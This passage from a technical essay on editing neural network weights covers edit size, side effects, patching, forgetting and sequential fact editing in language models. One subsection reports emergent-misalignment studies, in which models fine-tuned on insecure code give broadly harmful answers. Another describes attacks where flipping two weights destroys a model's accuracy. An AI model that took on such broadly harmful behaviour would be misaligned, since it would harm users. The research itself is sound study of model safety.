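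Gu and colleagues treat the multiple-choice test as a measure of what the model believes, but a model could also fail it because the edit doesn't carry over from answering a question to choosing among options. They checked that the order and wording of the options didn't cause the failures. The evidence comes from one dataset and models of up to 8 billion weights.

Knowing a fact includes being able to use it, and the evidence that edited models can do this is mixed. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model generated text that included Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings, a connection the edit had not specified. But ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when it is asked to name Seattle's iconic landmark, because that question never produces the key for "Space Needle".

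Park and Jo tested whether ordinary left-to-right models also update the facts that follow from an edit, using 100 single MEMIT edits about well-known subjects. In Qwen2.5 7B, 99 of the edits succeeded. The model then correctly answered only 6% of the questions whose answers follow logically from the new fact, and 39% of those that combine it with another fact. In Llama 3 8B, only 44 edits succeeded, and for those the scores were 19% and 45%. A minimal edit to a key–value store meets the condition it was given but changes little else, even the conclusions that should change with the fact. A maintainer who needs those conclusions has to specify them as further corrections.

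## Side effects on unrelated inputs: causes, sizes and tests

A minimal edit is worth computing only if small weight changes tend to leave a model's other answers unchanged. Experiments so far give mixed support for this, since some of the smallest edits did serious damage. One reason is that the size of a weight change depends partly on how the network's weights are scaled, and this scaling doesn't affect its answers.

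### Rescaling a network

If the input to a ReLU becomes ten times as large, so does its output. Multiplying every weight and bias in one layer by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten therefore leaves the network's output unchanged on every input.

For example, a network might have one input x and one hidden neuron, with a weight of 2 into the neuron and a weight of 1 out of it. At x = 1 it outputs 2. If the right output is 3, raising the second weight from 1 to 1.5 corrects the error. The rescaled network has weights of 20 and 0.1, so its second weight only has to rise from 0.1 to 0.15. The table also includes a version scaled the other way.

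| Weights | Change needed in the first weight | Change needed in the second weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 and 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 and 10 | 0.1 | 5 |

All six edits produce the same function, which outputs 3x for positive x and 0 otherwise. The largest edit is 200 times the size of the smallest, but their side effects are identical.

With more than one neuron, the scaling can also determine which edit is smallest. In the toy network of Refaeli and Katz, the misclassified input produces activations of 10 and 1, and the smallest L1 edit to the output layer changes a weight on the first neuron by 2.21. Suppose we multiply the second neuron's incoming weights by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100. The network's answers stay the same, but the activations are now 10 and 100, so the smallest edit moves to the second neuron and shrinks to 0.221. For the other input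 from the earlier examples, the activations change from 1 and 10 to 1 and 1,000. The edit of 2.21 reduced that input's margin from 22 to 19.79, but the edit of 0.221 reduces it from 22 to −199, which makes the answer wrong.

Norms can still rank edits to one layer's weights, because rescaling the whole previous layer shrinks all these edits by the same factor. Norms become unreliable when neurons within a layer have different scales, or when someone compares edits across layers or networks. Evans and Tanner's bound remains valid because it multiplies the edit's size by the network's sensitivity, which rises tenfold when the edit shrinks tenfold. ROME's weighted norm makes a similar adjustment within a single matrix.

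### Which weights change

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives an extreme example of how much the effect of a change depends on which weights are changed. Reversing the sign of two weights in ResNet-50, an image classifier with millions of weights, eliminated 99.8% of its accuracy. Two sign changes also reduced the accuracy of a language model with 30 billion weights from 78% to zero. But random sign changes caused no consistent loss in many of the 48 image classifiers tested, even after 100,000 changes.

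These were deliberate attacks, and an ordinary correction is unlikely to hit such weights by chance. But a minimal edit changes the weights with the most influence on the error, so that a small change is enough to correct it. If those weights also strongly affect the model's outputs on other inputs, minimizing the edit will select weights where even a small change does harm.

The same pattern appears in training. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights, using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small low-rank addition to them. Training only a random subset of the LoRA parameters left the models' predictions almost the same. Training carefully selected subsets changed the predictions far more, even though the weight changes had similar norms.

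### Patching the function instead of the weights

In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) object to minimal weight edits, arguing that the size of a weight change can be a poor measure of how much the function changes, since changing even one weight can affect outputs everywhere. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network that is active almost only around the faulty input.

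The method relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs that share an activation pattern. It has four steps:

1. Find the region that contains the faulty input, as a list of linear inequalities.
2. Use a linear program to find a linear function p(x) that corrects the output throughout the region, with the smallest possible maximum change.
3. Build a support network g(x) that outputs 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it. It reaches 0 once the input violates any inequality by 1/γ, so a larger γ gives a steeper edge.
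4. Add the following patch to the original output, where K is at least as large as p(x) can get in absolute value:

$$h(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(p(x)+K g(x)-K\big)-\text{ReLU}\big(-p(x)+K g(x)-K\big)$$

Inside the region, g is 1 and the patch equals p. Where g is 0, both terms are 0, so the original output is unchanged.

In Fu and Li's example, the network computes ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1, and its output should stay between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9) it outputs 2.6. Both neurons are on there, so the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). A patch that subtracts a third of this expression brings the whole region within the limits, and the output of 2.6 becomes 1.73. (The published patch subtracts half of x₁ + x₂ instead. That gives −0.3 at (0.2, 0.4), which is below the lower limit.)

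At (0.2, 0.9), the second neuron's sum is −0.5, so it is off. With γ = 10, the patch outputs zero there and the original output of 1 remains. At (0.6, 0.6), the output falls from 1.4 to 0.93, although 1.4 was acceptable. The patch changes the output across the whole region, including for inputs the network already handled correctly.

Fu and Li prove that if the patch's edge is steep enough, outputs stay exactly the same in every region that does not touch the patched one, and neighbouring regions that met the specification still meet it. They also prove that no other repair that is linear on the patched region has a smaller maximum change in output. REASSURE is therefore also a minimal edit, but it minimises the maximum change in output rather than the change in weights.

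#### Accuracy after patching

Fu and Li compared REASSURE with the output-layer edits of Goldberger and colleagues on the watermarked digit network. They couldn't run the older method's code, so they used its published repaired models. REASSURE left accuracy at 96.8% after both 1 and 25 corrections, while the output-layer edit reduced it to 87.5% after 1 and 6.7% after 25. The 87.5% figure is close to the 87% average that Goldberger and colleagues reported for L-infinity edits. Their L1 edits averaged 94%, so the comparison was probably with the more damaging of the two norms.

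The second test used a digit network with two hidden layers and an accuracy of 98.0%, and corrected errors the network had made on the test set. The table shows test accuracy in percent after the corrections.

| Errors corrected | REASSURE | Retraining | Fine-tuning | Decoupled method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 78.6 | 97.1 |
| 50 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 67.0 | 96.7 |
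| 100 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.9 | 96.1 |

The corrections themselves account for all of REASSURE's rise in accuracy, so the rise is not evidence of generalisation. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so correcting 100 of them adds one percentage point. The gains in the other three rows also match the number of corrections. As far as these figures show, the patches neither caused errors on other test images nor corrected any. At 20 and 50 errors, retraining gained 0.2 points more than its corrections account for, so it corrected some other images as well, but it needed the original training data.

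The largest test used a ten-class version of AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million weights. The errors came from a collection of difficult photographs. To keep the patch small, Fu and Li attached it to a late hidden layer. Accuracy on ordinary images was 83.1% before the corrections.

| Errors corrected | REASSURE | Retraining | Fine-tuning | Decoupled method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.5 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 82.1 |
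| 20 | 81.3 | 82.9 | 68.5 | 80.1 |
| 50 | 81.3 | 82.1 (96% of errors corrected) | 66.9 | 68.9 |

After 20 corrections, REASSURE had reduced accuracy by 1.8 points, more than retraining did, even though it barely changed the outputs. The largest change in any class's probability averaged 0.0012, compared with 0.43 for retraining. If the accuracy and probability figures cover the same images, most of the answers that became wrong must have been ones where the top two classes were almost equally probable. A small average change can still reduce accuracy if it affects inputs like these.

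Fu and Li also repaired 87 faulty regions in a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance network with three inputs. REASSURE took 2.5 seconds, lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%, and broke none of the 79 correct regions they checked. The decoupled method took 26 seconds and lowered accuracy to 85.6% when it edited the first hidden layer. When it edited the last layer, it lowered accuracy to 70.5% and broke 66% of the correct regions.

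#### The cost of a patch

The main drawback is the size of the extra network. The number of new weights in a patch is roughly proportional to the number of inputs times the number of inequalities. The collision-avoidance network, which has about 3,000 weights, needed only 66 new ones per region. Patches for images can be much larger because images have many more inputs. The digit network has 784 inputs and 512 hidden neurons, so one patch could need around 400,000 weights before redundant inequalities are removed, compared with about 269,000 in the network itself. For AlexNet, the patches added about 500,000 weights on average. Fu and Li estimate that this was 0.1% of what patches starting from the image would have needed, which implies about 500 million extra weights for a network of 60 million.

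Attaching the patch to a later layer makes the patch smaller but its effect less local. The patch then affects every image whose activations at that layer fall inside the region, no matter how different the images look. Fu and Li suggest that this could help a correction carry over to similar errors, but leave the question for later work.

Patching also requires a piecewise linear network, which excludes the smooth activation functions common in language models. A weight edit doesn't have this restriction and adds no extra network to store and run. It can also help with related errors, as the repairs of foggy digits did. A patch suits an isolated error in a modest ReLU network when the maintainer wants nothing else to change.

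### What predicts forgetting

REASSURE measures an edit by how much it changes the outputs. Research on language models has tested whether this kind of measure also predicts forgetting, the loss of old abilities during further training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared several measures of weight change with measures of how far the output probabilities had moved. Their best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

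$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

where p holds the original model's probabilities and q the new model's. It is zero when the two agree, and becomes large when the new model gives little probability to answers that used to be likely.

They ran the comparison on a small network that could classify both digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a right answer for an image of an even digit, and then measured how much accuracy it had lost on clothing. For each measure, they fitted a curve to predict this drop in accuracy. An R² of 1 would mean a perfect prediction.

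| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to new | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new to original | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Weight change, L2 weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Distance between output probabilities, L2 | 0.56 |
| Change in activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

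Some large weight changes caused no forgetting, and some small ones caused a lot. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test plain L2 or L-infinity, but even an L2 norm that took account of the old task predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence. The L2 distance between output probabilities did slightly worse than two of the three weight measures, so the choice of output measure also matters.

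Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the divergence only on the new task, so the prediction needs no data from the old one. They also found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own sampled answers, forgets less than supervised fine-tuning on answers from elsewhere. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the original model, much as a minimal edit does. Suppose the model gives an image of an even digit a probability of 0.3 of being a 4, 0.1 of being an 8 and 0.6 of being odd. Among the distributions that give only even answers, the one with the smallest divergence from new to original keeps the 4 and the 8 in the same proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest solution in this sense. When they fine-tuned the small network on labels chosen to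 minimise the divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

#### Weaker results in language models

The relationship between divergence and forgetting is looser in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments with a model of 3 billion weights gave an R² of 0.71. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across two small models, three training methods and three tasks. They too found that reinforcement learning had the smallest divergences and the least forgetting. But when they compared two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the one with the larger divergence sometimes caused less forgetting. For example, when they trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on a general-knowledge test, using its own correct answers produced a divergence of 39 and a loss of 34.6 points on other tasks, while using a larger model's answers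 produced a divergence of 48 and a loss of 28.9 points.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though each correlation comes from only six training runs.

When an edit corrects a single input, the divergence on that input cannot be used to distinguish a safe edit from a harmful one, because the correction itself determines most of it. For example, the three minimal edits to the toy network's output layer all leave the correct class exactly 0.1 ahead on the input they correct. With only two classes, that margin sets the probabilities, so all three edits have the same divergence on that input, about 0.74. But they shift the margin of the other input by 2.21, 4.38 and 22.1.

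The maintainer therefore has to measure the divergence on other inputs. *OPDArena* (2026) supports this. Across three kinds of training, changes in the model's predictions on tasks outside the training data tracked forgetting more consistently than changes on the training task did. *TMS* (2026) gives a guarantee for scores between 0 and 1:

$$|\text{change in average score}|\ \le\ \text{average of }\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{original})},$$

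where both averages are over the same prompts. The bound is very loose. To limit the change in accuracy to one percentage point, the divergence would have to be about 0.00005 or less on a typical prompt. It is more useful for ranking candidate edits than for certifying one.

### When the smallest edit is the broadest

Suppose the misclassified input activates two neurons. Neuron G has an activation of 10 on nearly every input, while neuron S has an activation of 2 on this input and is off on most others. An edit can close a deficit of 10 by changing a weight on G by 1 or a weight on S by 5. Changing the weight on S would leave most other inputs unaffected, but the smallest L1 edit changes the weight on G, which shifts the gap between the two classes by 10 on nearly every input.

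Recent work on emergent misalignment raises a similar question for language models. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful example, such as code with hidden security flaws, can begin to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. If becoming broadly harmful takes a smaller weight change than learning only the narrow behavior, a penalty on weight change might make the problem worse.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested whether a smaller weight change would have broader effects. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, which taught the model to write such code but produced almost no broad misalignment. They then repeated the training with increasingly strong penalties on the squared L2 norm of the weight change.

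| Strength of penalty | Insecure code | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 0.12% |
| 0.0001 | | 0.75% |
| 0.001 | | 0.62% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 1.12% |

The strongest penalty eliminated the narrow behaviour without producing much of the broad one. The rate in the last column rises from one answer in 800 to nine, but Drake and Eberstadt treat all four rates as background. The experiment used a single training run at each strength, and it can't show whether a penalty would preserve broad misalignment where it already exists, because there was almost none to begin with.

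Restricting the form of the edit made more difference than restricting its size. With the same data, LoRA training produced broadly misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% when all the weights could change. Drake and Eberstadt argue that a low-rank edit has too little capacity to learn the narrow task separately, so training instead strengthens a general tendency the model already has. Full fine-tuning isn't safe in general, though, because training on harmful medical advice had broad effects even when every weight could change.

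Some researchers think that broad misalignment is the easier solution for training to find. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various training schedules and found no strong runs that had less broad misalignment at a similar or lower training loss. This result is only weak evidence about the size of the weight change, because it concerns loss. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is more fragile than earlier work suggested, and that differences in the length of the training answers explained much of one apparent recovery from it. As of November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad effects as an open question. The example with neurons G and S proves that a change with broad effects can be smaller than a narrow one, but it is unsettled whether this explains what happens in language models.

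### Looking for drift in language models

Tests of fact editing usually check a fixed list of neighbouring facts, so they can miss many other things that an edit might disturb. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EVK-Bench to search more widely. It adds random noise to the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens, targeting the subject, the relation (such as "is located in") or the whole prompt. The original and edited models then receive the same noisy prompt, and the test compares their hidden states at the last token. A score of 100 means that the two states point in the same direction. The test doesn't need correct answers, so the maintainer can generate as many cases as they want.

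The benchmark has 6,000 noisy prompts and 5,000 ordinary ones on related subjects. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits. The locality columns give the usual scores on neighbouring or unrelated facts.

| Method | Efficacy, CounterFact | Locality, CounterFact | Locality, ZsRE | Similarity, noisy prompts | Similarity, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6.7 | 90.0 | 32.0 | 100 | 100 |
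| ROME | 75.1 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| MEMIT | 94.3 | 70.1 | 32.9 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.6 | 77.2 | 32.8 | 83.3 | 74.0 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit both scored slightly higher than the unedited model on ZsRE locality, so they showed no harm by that measure. But the similarity scores show that the edits considerably changed the model's hidden states. For this model, similarity was even lower on ordinary prompts than on noisy ones, so much of the benefit may come from comparing hidden states, with or without noise.

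It is harder to say how much of this drift matters, because a hidden state can change direction without changing the answer, and nobody has established which score is low enough to cause concern. Some of the drift may also be desirable. A mildly noisy version of an edited prompt still means much the same thing, so the model's response to it should change too.

These scores also describe the accumulated effect of 1,000 edits. The best evidence on single edits comes from *The Mirage of Model Editing*, which found only minor side effects on general abilities. A maintainer could still run the EVK-Bench procedure after one edit, since it requires only the model from before the edit and the model from after it.

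The noisy prompts can also help during editing. Liu and colleagues added a penalty to AlphaEdit's search for a target value. It penalises the KL divergence between the two models' predictions on such prompts. CounterFact locality rose from 77.2 to 80.0, while generalisation fell from 91.8 to 90.4. The similarity on noisy prompts rose only from 83.3 to 84.4.

### Testing an edit

The maintainer should keep a copy of the original model and compare the two versions' answers on each input. Total accuracy can stay the same when new errors offset corrections, or when an answer changes from one wrong class to another. In Fu and Li's digit test, REASSURE and retraining both reached 99.0% accuracy after 100 corrections, but retraining had changed the output probabilities about eight times as much. With a language model, it also helps to record the divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities,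 because an answer's margin over the alternatives can shrink a lot before the answer changes.

The test inputs should include a random sample of what the model will encounter in use and a separate sample of inputs that the edit is likely to disturb. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) states that a model loses an old fact when a competing answer gains on the right one by more than the original margin. The inputs most at risk are therefore those whose expected shift is large relative to their margin. For example, a shift of 1 changes the answer if the margin is 0.5, while even a shift of 3 leaves it unchanged if the margin is 20. In the output layer, the maintainer can calculate the shift exactly from the overlap between activations. In deeper layers, the maintainer can estimate it from gradients and, for a fact edit, look for subjects whose keys resemble the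 edited subject's key.

If the test finds broken answers, the maintainer can add them to the optimisation as constraints and compute the edit again. In the example with neurons G and S, suppose another input activates only G, at 10, and its correct answer leads by a gap of 8. The edit of size 1 reduces that gap by 10, which makes the answer wrong. If the maintainer requires this input's output to stay exactly the same, the edit can't use G and grows to 5. If the maintainer requires only that the answer stay right, with a gap of at least 0.1, the edit can change G by 0.79 and S by 1.05, for a total of 1.84. This edit is much smaller, but it leaves the protected answer barely right, so a larger required gap would be wise for important answers.

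A constraint protects only the inputs it applies to, as Papusha and colleagues' experiment with ten protected digit images showed. The edited model is certain to pass on inputs used as constraints, so the maintainer needs fresh ones for the final test. That test must also exclude any inputs the maintainer used to choose between candidate edits.

If the fix changes none of the model's answers on the n random inputs in the final test, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of change is below about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of no changes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Seeing no changes on 300 inputs therefore puts the rate below about 1%, and seeing none on 3,000 puts it below about 0.1%. For a model that answers a million questions a day, a rate just under 0.1% would mean almost 1,000 changed answers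 daily. If one of the n answers changes, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The limit applies only to the random sample and to other inputs of the same kind. Inputs chosen because they are at risk don't represent normal use, so their rate of change is likely to be much higher and should be reported separately. These inputs are still necessary because a random sample can easily miss a small group. Suppose questions about the edited subject's closest neighbours make up one in 10,000 questions, and the edit breaks all of them. A random sample of 3,000 questions would contain none of them about 74% of the time, and the edit would pass.

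## Making many corrections, together or one after another

A maintainer with several errors to fix can correct them as a batch, using one optimisation to look for the smallest edit that fixes them all. The maintainer can also fix each error as it turns up, starting from the weights that the previous edit left. Each edit in this sequence is the smallest change from the current weights, but the calculation does not include the errors that earlier edits corrected.

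### When corrections in a batch conflict

Every error in a batch adds constraints, and the edit has to meet them all at once. The required weight change gets larger when two inputs have similar representations at the edited layer but need opposite corrections.

Suppose a neuron in the output layer has two incoming weights. Input A produces the activations (1, 0), and its score must rise by at least 1. Input B produces (1, 0.1), and its score must fall by at least 1. Either correction alone needs an L2 change of about 1. Together they require

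$$\delta_1\ge 1,\qquad \delta_1+0.1\,\delta_2\le -1,$$

so δ₂ must be −20 or lower, and the smallest edit has size 20.02. An unrelated input with activations (0, 1) then loses 20 points of score, compared with 0.1 if the maintainer had corrected only B. If B's activations were (1, 0.01), δ₂ would have to be −200. If they were exactly (1, 0), no edit to this layer could work.

If both scores had needed to rise by 1, the edit (1, 0) would have corrected both. For two activation vectors of length 1 at an angle φ, the smallest edit that changes both scores by 1 has size 1/sin(φ/2) if the changes are in opposite directions and 1/cos(φ/2) if they are in the same direction.

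The pseudoinverse formula for several inputs has the same problem. Evans and Tanner point out that an exact edit can become very large when the correction depends on directions that are only weakly present in the activations. The maintainer can leave those directions out if slightly different outputs are acceptable. That doesn't help with A and B, because only the weak direction distinguishes them, and leaving it out removes nearly the whole correction. Editing an earlier layer, where the two inputs may differ more, is more likely to work.

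### How a later edit undoes an earlier one

Now suppose B's activations are (0.8, 0.6), which overlap with A's but aren't nearly parallel to them. The maintainer corrects A first, with the edit (1, 0). This also raises B's score by 0.8, so B's score now has to fall by 1.8 instead of 1. The smallest L2 edit for B is (−1.44, −1.08), which lowers A's score by 1.44. A's score ends 0.44 below where it began, so its answer is wrong again, by a wider margin than before the edits.

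Alternating between the two eventually works. Each further pass reduces A's shortfall to 64% of its previous value, and the shortfall drops below 0.1 after seven passes. The weights approach (1, −3), the solution a batch correction would have given directly. Repeated passes over the facts helped Yang, Tang and colleagues' fine-tuning for the same reason.

### Batches of labels in a digit network

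Goldberger and colleagues measured how damage grows with batch size. In the digit network with 100 watermarks, they computed the smallest output-layer edits that changed the labels of several watermarks at once.

| Labels changed | L-infinity: mean size | L-infinity: mean accuracy (range) | L1: mean size | L1: mean accuracy (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.87 (0.86 to 0.88) | 27.95 | 0.94 (0.56 to 0.97) |
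| 2 | 0.43 | 0.79 (0.76 to 0.88) | 51.12 | 0.90 (0.56 to 0.97) |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.80) | 118.09 | 0.86 (0.51 to 0.97) |
| 25 | 1.86 | 0.09 (0.003 to 0.41) | | |
| 100 | 2.18 | 0.05 | | |

The unedited network had an accuracy of 0.97. After the edit that changed all 100 labels, it did worse than random guessing among ten digits. Accuracy fell because the constraints didn't cover ordinary digits, not because later edits undid earlier ones. The solver handled each set of labels jointly and always found the smallest solution. Edit size was a poor guide to the harm, since going from 5 labels to 25 made the edit only 2.4 times as large but removed most of the remaining accuracy.

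The network had been trained to retain these labels, so correcting ordinary errors may reduce accuracy less. When Refaeli and Katz corrected two real errors in their own digit network with an L-infinity edit, mean accuracy was still about 0.92.

One of the L1 edits targeted five of the 100 labels but changed 80, with no significant loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. The watermarks evidently depended on a few shared neurons. This would help someone removing related errors. But if the 100 labels had been earlier corrections, the edit would have undone 75 that it didn't target, and a test on ordinary digits would not have detected this.

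### Collapse in language models

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies, one led by Gu and one by Gupta, in which the early fact editors ROME and MEMIT ruined a model's general abilities within a few hundred sequential edits.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, measured the decline in more detail. They edited Llama 3.1 8B one ZsRE fact at a time, had it generate free-form answers, and used another language model to judge them. The table shows efficacy in percent.

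| Method | 1 edit | 10 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 80 | 74 | 69 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 75 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MEMIT failed abruptly. A check after 500 edits would have found little wrong, but by 1,000 the model answered nothing correctly. AlphaEdit declined slowly, but after all the edits in the dataset, the model answered only 9% of the questions that required reasoning from a new fact.

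Ren and colleagues conclude that weight editing consistently damages a model's core abilities, but AlphaEdit was an exception in their results, at least for short sequences of edits. They edited a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights that reasons at length before answering. Before editing, it averaged 53.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. After 100 edits, it averaged 53.1% with AlphaEdit and zero with ROME.

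For every method and number of edits the study tested, efficacy was at least as high on errors the model held with high confidence as on those it held with low confidence. With single MEMIT edits, for example, it was 85% against 66%. We might expect high-confidence errors to be harder to fix, because a larger deficit needs a larger edit. The initial deficit may have mattered so little because fact editors keep optimizing until the new answer is very probable, whatever its initial probability.

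### Why the damage accumulates

Many small edits can add up to a large change. If 10,000 edits each have an L2 norm of 1, their sum has a norm of 10,000 when they all point in the same direction and 100 when they are all perpendicular to one another.

Gupta and colleagues tracked this total in Llama 3 8B over 10,000 CounterFact edits, made in batches of 100. The L2 norm of the edited matrices rose with every batch, ending at more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and about twice with AlphaEdit. A language model's final hidden state is the sum of what all its layers add, so a layer with much larger weights outweighs the others. Editing raised layer 8's share of the total size of these contributions from about 1% to 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. The five layers that MEMIT edited supplied 85% in total after editing.

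*Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports the same steady growth when fine-tuning repeatedly changes one part of a model, so the problem isn't specific to fact-editing methods.

Ren and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the hidden states rather than the weights. Hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. For each direction k, they compare the shift that an edit causes, c_k, with the usual size of the activity there, s_k:

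$$R_k=\frac{|c_k|}{s_k}.$$

A shift of 0.02 is negligible in a direction where the normal activity, s_k, is 10, but it is twice the normal activity where s_k is 0.01. If 100 edits each add this shift with the same sign, the total shift in the weak direction reaches 200 times the normal activity. The theory predicts this linear growth only while the directions stay fixed, and Ren and colleagues found that the weak ones soon drift.

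The measurements support the theory only weakly. In the DeepSeek model, one AlphaEdit edit pushed R_k above 1 in 99.98% of directions in six of the seven layers examined, yet 100 such edits barely affected its performance in mathematics. The measured shifts were also almost identical for AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME from layer 10 to layer 30, which is odd for methods that compute different edits. R_k did rise as MEMIT's and ROME's efficacy fell, but any quantity that grows with the number of edits would show the same correlation. Ren and colleagues call the framework a falsifiable hypothesis.

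*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to damage to the strongest directions of the weight matrices, because general abilities depend on them. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one suspected cause and check whether the collapse goes away, and so far these experiments favour norm growth as the cause.

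### Limiting the growth of the weights

Gupta and colleagues added a penalty on the squared L2 norm of the weight change to MEMIT's objective, and stopped the search for a target value as soon as the new answer became the most probable one in every context used. Without this early stopping, MEMIT gave edited facts an average probability of 77% in Llama 3, compared with 49% for facts the model had learned in training.

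These scores are for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits. Efficacy again compares the new answer only with the old one, so chance is 50%, and plain MEMIT did no better than that.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| With early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| With norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| With both (ENCORE) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |

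The penalty accounted for most of the improvement, but the model still wrote very repetitive text without early stopping. ENCORE kept performance on six general tasks close to the original and took 3.35 seconds per edit, less than half of MEMIT's time. The penalty helped AlphaEdit much less. Any such penalty also restricts each correction, so an error that is hard to fix may remain.

#### Sequences of up to two million edits

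The longest sequences of edits come from methods that rescale each edit using statistics from all earlier ones. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports up to 2 million edits. For each fact, the method takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the edited layer's output, subtracts the average gradient over all edits so far, and divides by the standard deviation. It then solves a penalised least-squares problem for the weight change. Subtracting the average removes the component of the gradient that all edits share, which would otherwise move the weights in the same direction every time.

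In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain assumptions this keeps the expected size of each edit bounded and makes unrelated edits nearly perpendicular. They also found that edits succeed more often after earlier edits, because the running statistics are then more accurate. Their version, StableEdit, therefore starts with warm-up edits. On the WikiBigEdit dataset with Llama 3 8B, its efficacy was 81.2% after 17,000 edits and 72.4% after 500,000, and each edit took about 0.1 seconds.

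Removing the normalisation lowered efficacy on Mistral 7B from 78.9% to 39.1%, exactly the unedited model's score. This result is less informative than it looks, because the score fell when the edits became too weak to have any effect, not because the model collapsed.

It is also unclear how well a model works after so many edits. Ma and colleagues tested general abilities only up to 30,000 edits, on five language-understanding tasks, and *UltraEdit* does not answer the question for 2 million. After 500,000 edits with StableEdit, the locality score was 53.8, compared with 38.9 for the unedited model. This rise means that the edits changed answers they were supposed to leave alone, even if many of the changes were improvements. In tests by Gu, Huang and colleagues, UltraEdit and other editors also showed surface compliance.

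Results for a single method can vary widely with the set-up. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports 2% efficacy for AlphaEdit after 15,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3, while Ma and colleagues, editing 100 facts at a time, measured 86% after 20,000. Ren and colleagues raised AlphaEdit's efficacy from 37% to 67% on their ZsRE test just by making its L2 penalty ten times stronger. A published edit count is therefore weak evidence of how many edits a different model, with different settings, can take.

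### Solving again, or protecting earlier corrections

The surest way to stop edits from undoing one another is to keep the original weights and a list of all corrections, and each time a correction is added, to solve again for one weight change that satisfies the whole list. Goldberger and colleagues' repair loop for the aircraft network worked this way. The order of the corrections then doesn't matter, and the maintainer can withdraw one by deleting it from the list and solving again.

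Solving again for all known errors each time a new one turns up takes more computation as errors accumulate. If 100 errors turn up one at a time, this means handling 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 errors in total. Solving after every ten new errors reduces the total to 550, but leaves known errors uncorrected in the meantime. Each new solution can also disturb different inputs, so all the side-effect tests have to be run again.

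Fact editors can also make corrections in batches. MEMIT handled 10,000 ZsRE facts in one batch, but it failed before reaching 1,000 when Ren and colleagues added facts one at a time. The two tests used different models and scoring, so adding facts one at a time probably explains only part of the gap.

If solving again is too slow, the maintainer can constrain the next edit to preserve earlier corrections. In the example with A at (1, 0) and B at (0.8, 0.6), the edit for B must leave A's score unchanged, so it can change only the second weight, which A doesn't use. That weight must change by −3, which increases the size of the edit from 1.8 to 3. AlphaEdit includes a softer form of this constraint.

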